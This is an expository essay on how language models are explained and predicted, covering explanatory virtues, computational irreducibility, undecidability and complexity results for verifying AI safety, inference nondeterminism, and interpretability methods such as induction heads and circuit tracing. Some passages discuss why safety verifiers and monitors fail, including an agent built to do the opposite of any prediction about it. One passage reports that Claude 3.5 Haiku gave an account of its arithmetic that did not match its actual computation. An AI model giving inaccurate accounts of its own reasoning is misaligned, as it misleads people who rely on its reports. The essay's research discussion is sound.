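Researchers need a way to choose between explanations, because two can look equally valid and still contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports one such case, in which two teams analysing the same algorithmic task proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. The paper's Explanatory Virtues Framework collects criteria from the philosophy of science and gives formulas for most of them.

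Accuracy is the probability P(x | E) that an explanation E gives to the data x that it was built to explain. Fruitfulness is the same quantity for data that nobody had seen at the time. For simplicity they offer three measures: the number of things the explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also want explanations to be "hard to vary", which means that no small change to E should increase

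log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the complexity of E.

With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200 prompts about France, half of which ask for the capital. The explanation "it answers 'Paris' half the time" gives each result a probability of ½, so the first term is −200. The explanation "it answers 'Paris' when the prompt asks for the capital" might fit 196 prompts. If it gives its predictions a probability of 0.98, the first term is about −28, so it scores better if it takes less than about 172 bits more to state. Suppose an exception for prompts in Welsh takes 20 bits to state. Correcting one of the four errors raises the first term by less than 6 bits, so an exception that corrected only one would lower the score. If all four errors were in Welsh, the exception would raise the first term by about 22 bits and improve the score.

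These figures depend on the language used to state the explanation, and no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and they list a clear definition of simplicity as a task for future research. The formula is therefore better for comparing similar explanations than for giving any one of them an absolute score.

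The forward pass does surprisingly well by these criteria. It is almost perfectly accurate on both new and old prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, be testable and trace a continuous chain of causes, and the forward pass arguably does all of this. But it takes 128 billion bits to state, because the model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each. It is also easy to vary, since removing the last digits of the weights makes it shorter and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. These results give a numerical basis for Putnam's verdict that such a calculation is an explanation, but a terrible one.

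An explanation can predict a model's answers to ordinary prompts and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a researcher claims that a pattern of numbers inside the model represents France, and that a later step uses it to find the capital. She can test this by replacing the pattern with the one that occurs for Poland and letting the model continue. If her explanation is right, the answer should change to "Warsaw", and answers unrelated to countries should stay the same. If the model still answers "Paris", she is wrong about the mechanism, even if her explanation fitted the original prompts. Anyone can recalculate the forward pass after such a change, but the calculation doesn't show which of the billions of numbers to replace.

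## Predicting a model's output without running it

A 500-token answer from a model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 trillion additions and multiplications. Doing this arithmetic beforehand on another computer gives the answer early, but it is still running the model. A more useful prediction requires a predictive shortcut, a method that answers a question about a model with less computation than the forward passes it replaces. Whether a method is a shortcut depends on the question. A method that takes as much computation as generating a hundred answers is useless for predicting whether the model will refuse one prompt, but it saves a great deal of computation when finding the refusal rate over a million prompts.

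Storing the results of earlier work saves repeating it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of endgame tables, which list the results of chess positions with few pieces left. A program with such a table can look up results it would otherwise have to search for, although building the table took work. A file of a chatbot's past answers saves work in the same way but doesn't help with new prompts, so shortcuts that cover cases nobody has run are more interesting.

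### A sum and a cellular automaton

Adding the integers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result, 500,000,500,000, in three operations, and takes three for any n.

Rule 30 is almost as easy to state, but nobody knows a formula of this kind for it. It starts with a row of white cells containing a single black one, and each new row follows from the row above. With 1 for black and 0 for white, let q be the cell directly above the new one, and p and r its left and right neighbours. Then

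new cell = p + q + r + qr (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. The column below the first black cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Working out its nth entry directly takes on the order of n² cell updates, or about a trillion for the millionth entry. Stephen Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column. One of them is whether finding the nth entry always takes an effort at least proportional to n.

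Without the term qr, the formula describes Rule 150, which does have a shortcut. If the rows are numbered from 1, a cell in the column next to the centre is black when its row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. Row 96 is 1100000 in binary, which ends in five zeros, so its cell is black. Row 1,000,000 ends in six zeros in binary, so its cell is white. Finding that cell's colour this way takes a check of at most 20 binary digits instead of about a trillion updates.

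The known improvements for Rule 30 are much smaller. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) combines several steps into one larger rule. This reduces the work from order n² to order n²/log n but uses more memory.

A shortcut may exist even if nobody has found it. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit of π required finding all the earlier digits. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute it without them, although the amount of computation still grows at least in proportion to n.

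Rates can be easier to predict than single cases. The Rule 30 column has 500,768 black entries in its first million and 500,025,038 in its first billion. About half of the next billion are probably black too, although nobody has proved that the proportion tends to one half. Similarly, someone might predict a chatbot's refusal rate well without knowing which prompts it will refuse.

### Computational irreducibility and weak emergence

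Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no way to significantly reduce the work of finding out what it does. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible but has not proved it. Zwirn and Delahaye define the idea formally in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). Roughly, a function f is irreducible if computing f(n) requires computing f(1), f(2), ..., f(n − 1), or something very close to them. They prove that no method of computing an irreducible function is faster than simulation. Showing that a particular system meets such a definition is much harder. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), this has not been done even for Rule 110, a relative of Rule 30 that can carry out any computation.

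In "Weak Emergence" (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts and their rules, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. An example is whether a starting pattern in the Game of Life will grow for ever. A chatbot's refusal rate would be weakly emergent if nobody could get it from the weights except by running the model. Anyone who calls the rate weakly emergent therefore needs evidence that there is no shortcut. Researchers who speak of "emergent misalignment" usually mean instead that nobody trained the model to behave that way.

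*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that a language model that repeatedly receives its own output can simulate any algorithm on any input. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that some problems with inputs of length n can be solved in about n² steps but not in close to n steps. If a prompt makes the model work through such a problem, no method can predict the final answer in close to n steps for every n.

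Even when a model is simulating an algorithm, predicting its output can take far less computation than running the model. If the model simulates a known algorithm at 16 billion operations per token, anyone who recognises the algorithm can run it directly on an ordinary computer. Lewandowski and colleagues show that untrained models with random weights can simulate any algorithm. The existence of some unpredictable prompts is therefore weak evidence about what training has produced, or about the prompts people usually send.

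In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studied grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, and looked for an arrangement of the rules that would make a pattern survive for exactly 50 steps. His program randomly changed one cell's rule at a time and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse. It found many solutions, most of which looked complicated and had no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, using the second rule in one well-placed cell, but the random search did not usually find it.

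Wolfram concludes that trained systems use whatever complicated processes happen to work, and that nobody should expect a general explanation of how they work in detail. The experiments show that a search can miss a simple mechanism when one exists, but they do not prove that the mechanisms it finds are irreducible, let alone those in a large language model. Wolfram writes only that "we can expect" them to be. He also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, such as the smooth curves engineers see when they plot a large model's error during training. He leaves open whether these pockets will concern anything people care about.

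*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) gives an informal reason to expect few shortcuts. If a learning system could be simulated with less computation, it would probably have learned to use the more efficient process itself. The argument is weaker because the usual training loss rewards only accurate probabilities, not efficiency, and a standard transformer does about as much arithmetic for the last word of a proverb as for a difficult step in a proof. Speculative decoding gives direct evidence that some of this computation is unnecessary. In this method, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) reported that this made generation two to three times faster with the same output, which requires the small model to guess correctly often. The large model still has to run because nobody knows in advance which guesses are wrong.

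### Rice's theorem

Another argument is that no general method of prediction can exist. It uses a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a forbidden sentence. Take any program A and write a program B that runs A without showing its output and then prints the sentence. B prints the sentence if and only if A finishes, so checking B would determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

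A model that may write unlimited intermediate text can simulate any program, so the argument seems to apply to it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the argument to show that no method can decide, for every AI model, whether all its outputs are acceptable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies it to agents, which are models that can run programs on a computer. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. For a suitable p, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the agent will run q. The difficulty comes entirely from p, since the agent itself is trivially simple.

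Every predictor provably fails on some agent. The agent gets the prediction about its own behaviour and then does the opposite, running a dangerous program if the prediction was "safe" and a harmless one if it was "unsafe".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and claims that no verifier can certify that a general AI system will behave safely on all inputs. This does not follow for a particular system. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to check. For example, suppose a filter deletes the letter z from everything a computer prints. The computer can still carry out any computation and write the results in the other letters, but it never prints a z.

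Melo and colleagues accordingly recommend building systems so that a proof is possible. They describe a filter that judges each output and replaces a bad one with a standard acceptable one. The filter needs a rule for judging outputs, which raises Dullien's problem of how to define "undesirable". Checking text for a particular letter is also much easier than checking programs for danger. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of banned programs would have to cover every other program that behaves the same way, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can recognise all of those.

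### Finite memory

Rice's and Turing's theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷ possible full contexts. Under greedy decoding, each one determines the next, so a model that has run for more steps than this must have repeated a context and will keep repeating itself forever. Running the model past that number of steps would therefore always determine whether it stops, but would take too long for anyone to complete.

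Commercial services also limit the number of tokens in an answer. Running a model without tools up to that limit therefore always shows what it will do for one prompt and a fixed choice of random numbers. It is harder to make statements that hold for all prompts. Melo and colleagues note that an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so checking every input is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. They suggest that checking 2⁸⁰ cases might be tractable, but not 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A context of 100,000 tokens holds about 1.6 million bits, which gives about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

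Limiting the length of the prompt is not enough by itself. Franco and Gershenson restrict their simple agent to inputs below a chosen length. There are finitely many such inputs, so a complete table of safe and unsafe inputs exists. But no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length, because the programs the agent runs still have no time limit.

If the context, the values and the running time are all bounded, the question becomes decidable, but Franco and Gershenson show that it is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For real systems, then, the obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability.

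### Checking a network for every input

Checking whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a forbidden range can take a lot of computation, even for a small network. In a feed-forward ReLU network, each unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If we know which units have a positive z, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve. But each unit's z may or may not be positive, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

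Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. Someone who is shown a bad input can quickly confirm it, but no known method always finds one quickly if it exists. The proof uses the fact that ReLU units can carry out logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. By combining such units one can build a network that gives a particular output only if its inputs solve a given logical puzzle. A fast method for checking all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think impossible.

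Transformers are harder still in the worst case. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every one of the idealised transformers common in theoretical work. An algorithm does exist when the numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real computers, but in some of these cases the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so provably no algorithm can always solve it quickly.

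Explanations can be hard to find as well. A circuit is a part of a network claimed to carry out a particular computation, and a researcher may want the smallest one that is enough to produce a certain output. With 300 units, there are again 2³⁰⁰ possible selections. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that many searches of this type are intractable for simple feed-forward networks, often even when an approximate answer would be enough. They also identify fast methods for answering more modest questions about circuits.

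All these results concern the worst case, meaning that any method will be slow or wrong on some networks. The proofs use networks designed to encode difficult puzzles. Nobody designs a chatbot's weights this way, so trained models might be much easier to analyse. For example, in the same paper, Katz and colleagues checked properties of 45 trained networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Their program could prove several of these properties because it seldom had to consider both cases for most of the units.

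Despite this success, large language models may still be hard to check, because they have millions of units and attention makes the equations more complicated. Users can also make an agent's behaviour hard to predict by giving it a hard problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to compute the billionth entry of the Rule 30 column and to delete a folder if that entry is black. Predicting whether a reliable agent will delete the folder is then as hard as finding the entry, however simple the agent's weights are. But few users write such prompts, and someone estimating how often an agent deletes folders could treat them as a separate case. How hard it is to predict trained models on ordinary prompts remains an empirical question, and for some averages researchers have found estimates that need less computation than sampling.

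### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero. This happens because the setting does not fix the numerical operations, which Sunehag lists among the things that determine a run.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, illustrates this with 0.1 and 10²⁰. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

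Thinking Machines found that answers vary mainly because a server handles several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the software divides up long sums, and so the order of addition. Willison (2025), reporting the finding, stressed that the batch size depends on how busy the server is and that the problem is not specific to graphics processors. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parts of a graphics processor finish their work, but a typical forward pass avoids the operations for which that order matters.

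The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. If one has a probability of 0.4001 and the other 0.4000, a small rounding error can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, which becomes part of the input for every later step. Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

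The effect can be large enough to disturb scientific comparisons. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model, which writes long intermediate texts before answering, and found that its accuracy under greedy decoding varied by up to 9 per cent with the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors. Even a perfect calculation of f(x; θ) could therefore predict the wrong text if it ignored the hardware and the other users' requests in the batch.

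Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the order of addition independent of the batch. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change makes the model somewhat slower. Later in September 2025, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reported that their version slowed generation by about a third on average.

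## Reading algorithms out of the weights

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies simplified transformers to make it easier to recover their algorithms from their weights. These models have one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with both attention and a feed-forward network.

### Multiplying out one layer

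Take a model with a single attention layer, ignoring the rescaling steps and position vectors. Let tᵢ be a column of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix E gives that token's vector, xᵢ = Etᵢ.

An attention head is one of the layer's weighted averages. For position i, it gives position j the weight Aᵢⱼ. V is its value matrix, and a further matrix O turns the averaged values back into a vector of the original length. The model adds the results of all the heads to xᵢ and multiplies the sum by the last matrix, U, to get the scores:

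scoresᵢ = U(xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ OV xⱼ)

Each head h has its own A, O and V. Replacing x with Et and multiplying out the bracket gives

scoresᵢ = (UE)tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (UOVE)tⱼ

So the model is a sum of one direct path and one term per head. The direct path is the product UE, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much the current token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. This table can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each head has a table of the same size, UOVE, which gives the effect of an earlier token on the next-token scores when the head attends to it, meaning gives it a large weight.

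A third table determines the attention weights. With Q and K for the query and key matrices, Aᵢⱼ is proportional to

exp(tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ / √d)

where the superscript T turns a column into a row or flips a matrix in the same way. EᵀQᵀKE therefore has one number for each pair of a current token and an earlier token.

These tables reveal mistakes that would be puzzling if we saw only the model's outputs. Suppose a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" or "at", and attending to "keep" adds 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head then helps by adding 2 to "mind" after "keep … in" and 2 to "bay" after "keep … at". But it also adds 2 to "bay" after "keep … in" and 2 to "mind" after "keep … at". It can't avoid this, because the current token appears only in the attention table, which sets one weight for all possible next tokens. Elhage and colleagues often found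 errors of this kind in the tables of their trained models.

Here one can read behaviour directly from the weights, but each table has 2.5 billion entries. One can partly summarise them, and in one model 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy earlier tokens. Even so, Elhage and colleagues say they understand the model only as one might understand a large database. They understand how the algorithm works, but nobody can hold all of it in their head.

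### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer has written. A reader who sees "Zoltan Perge wrote to his sister. Zoltan" expects "Perge" next, even if the name is new to them. If, for simplicity, each word is one token, a one-layer model can copy "Perge" only if its weights already make it a plausible successor to "Zoltan", which is unlikely for a rare name.

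In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can attend to the previous token. At the position of "Perge", it adds some information about "Zoltan", so the vector there becomes

yⱼ = xⱼ + O′V′xⱼ₋₁

where O′ and V′ belong to that first head. A head in the second layer compares its query at the current position with the key at position j. Ignoring any first-layer changes to the query, the comparison is

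(Qxᵢ)·(Kyⱼ) = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) + (Qxᵢ)·(KO′V′xⱼ₋₁)

The last term compares the current token with the token before position j. If training has made this term large whenever the two tokens match, the second "Zoltan" will attend strongly to "Perge", because "Perge" comes after the first "Zoltan". The head's output table then raises the score of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues call this an induction head. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that the token after that copy will come next.

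The researchers first noticed the pattern in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where it helped to predict the tokens that make up "Dursley" and "Potters". A famous paragraph is weak evidence, since a model might have learned which words belong together. So they tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of English was no help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current one. The weights also fitted the theory. In all the induction heads, the matrix that compares tokens was strongly biased towards matching identical ones, and the output matrix was strongly biased towards copying.

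Elhage and colleagues report that large models contain many induction heads built in the same way. However, the method helped little with feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

### Addition on a circle

The one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did include a feed-forward layer, but it had to learn only one task. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these pairs early but learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a pattern called grokking.

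The algorithm they found in the weights treats numbers as angles. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs with the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last matrices then give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when c is the right answer.

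A clock with seven hours shows how this works. To add 5 and 4 with k = 1, each hour is an angle of 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so the inputs are at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. The right answer is indeed 2, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
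| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With two, it leads by 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

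To check this account, Nanda and colleagues first measured how well it fit the network. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in all the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on the cosines, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's output that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

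The network improves when researchers keep only the part they understand, presumably because the rest is mostly noise, some of it left over from memorising the training examples. Their account is a better description of how the network gets answers right than of its exact output.

The account also showed that the circular algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes of training, long before the results on new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came when the network lost what it had memorised. But the researchers could measure this gradual progress only because they knew from the finished network which frequencies to look for, and they say they could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

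Researchers have since found that some networks add by taking the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of combining the angles by multiplication. For 5 and 4, the midpoint lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees, and doubling that gives 462.9 again. The multiplication method is called "clock" and the midpoint method "pizza", and one network can contain both. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the original account to other operations, such as combining permutations of a list, but a later team found a different algorithm in networks trained in the same way on permutations.

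*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these accounts describe one algorithm at different levels of detail. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number below 91 must be 10 if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and only the right answer scores well in all the sets. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus in networks with trainable embeddings or several layers. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in networks with up to four layers. The difference between clock and pizza therefore doesn't matter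 for understanding how the answer emerges, though it probably does for editing the network.

A computation may also look disorderly only because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if one replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. The network turns multiplication into addition of these logarithms, which it performs on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives 3⁹. Since 3⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, this equals 3³, which leaves 6, the same remainder as 5 × 4 = 20.

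### Tracing one answer in a language model

Nobody knows in advance which sines or logarithms to look for in a model trained on ordinary text. Its individual units are also hard to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for dealing with this in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025).

The researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers. It has far more units than the original, but training penalises it for using many of them at once. As a result, each unit tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as the name of a city or a number ending in 6. Each of these units, or features, reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder to create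 the replacement model.

For a particular prompt, the researchers then fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, so that the final result matches the original model's. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is its activity times a constant. If a feature for "6 plus 9" has an activity of 2 and the constant linking it to a feature for "ends in 5" is 1.5, the first feature contributes 3 to the second. In an attribution graph, the features, error terms, input tokens and output scores are points, and the contributions are arrows between them. Researchers usually remove the weakest arrows and group similar features by hand.

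Anthropic's researchers used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model at the time, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths. One estimates the sum from the rough size of both numbers, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only possible answer is 95. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem in that two incomplete facts are enough to determine the answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation the researchers had found.

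The researchers drew each graph from a replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. They test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies. For instance, if they replace the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "6 plus 8", the answer should end in 4.

The method often fails to produce an explanation. Anthropic's researchers report that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Some of the gaps come from how they build the graph. Because they hold the attention weights fixed, the graph can show that a model copied information from answer B in a multiple-choice question, but not why it attended to B instead of C. The error terms are parts of the computation that nobody has explained. It is also hard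 to see when a feature matters because something has suppressed it. Each graph covers only one prompt, so researchers need further experiments to find out whether the same mechanism operates on others.

Other researchers can now check such work on open models. Anthropic supported the development of *circuit-tracer*, a free program that produces these graphs, and applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

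*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a more mathematical account of a whole skill, Claude 3.5 Haiku's ability to break lines in text of a fixed width. If lines have 40 characters and the current one has 35, a nine-letter word has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it needs some way to count characters. The researchers found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, and the line width along a similar curve. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they line up when the end of the line is a certain distance away. The model then combines this distance with the length of the next word. Describing the curve took far fewer terms than listing the many features that each marked a short stretch of it. The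 geometry also helped the researchers construct texts that disrupted the count.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

All these claims have the form "the network carries out this algorithm", and that phrase needs a definition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that distinguishes a faithful summary of the network's low-level causes from an explanation that is merely plausible.

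It requires a translation τ from the network's internal states to the variables of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable has the same consequences on both sides:

τ(result of the changed network) = result of the changed algorithm

for every change in a specified set. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for Poland is an example of such a change, called an interchange intervention.

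Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might first compute S = a + b and then add c, or first compute T = b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same answers, so no number of ordinary tests can distinguish them. A researcher can instead run the network on 1, 2, 3 and separately on 4, 5, 9, then copy the values of one group of units from the second run into the first and let the network finish. If those units hold S, then S becomes 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold T, then T becomes 14 and the output should be 1 + 14 = 15. If the output is still 6, the units probably hold neither.

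A network seldom passes every such test, so researchers report the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues extend the definition to features spread over overlapping groups of units, which are common in language models. They also note that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy. Still, someone has to think of the algorithm first, and finding the smallest circuit that carries it out is often computationally intractable.

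### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler operations compute this, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

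They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer in every case with the rest of the network deleted. On average, the units of each circuit could be read as logical operations in 536 different ways. They also started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

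The first result shows that the circuit can work alone, but the full network may rely on a different circuit that does the same job. The matches under intervention are stronger evidence, because they come from a test designed to identify the actual causes.

One reply is that "exclusive or" is too easy. It has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a hypothesis about a language model has to hold for many different prompts. The results give this some support, since networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, although the number stopped falling significantly after four operations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ but think someone needs to show why the problem would disappear. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found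 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Stricter criteria might also help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. In these experiments, simplicity alone did not single out one explanation.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks share an explanation, which can sometimes be answered without knowing the explanation. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they produce more implementations of the same algorithm by changing parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour, then compare the implementations' internal states.

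They tested the method on transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Similarity scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times its size. But they would still need another way to determine which of several interpretations of the small model is correct.

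One can also accept several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two circuits both predict what a model will do and how to change it, an engineer may not care which is the true one, though she should if they disagree about an intervention that nobody has tried yet.

### Complete accounts or useful ones

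Researchers now disagree about whether to settle for explanations that are useful but incomplete. Neel Nanda, who worked out the algorithm for modular addition, went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a practical problem, such as finding out whether a model is hiding something, and choose a task that lets them measure success. They try the simplest method first, even if that is just asking the model questions. They accept a partial explanation if it works better on the task than the alternatives.

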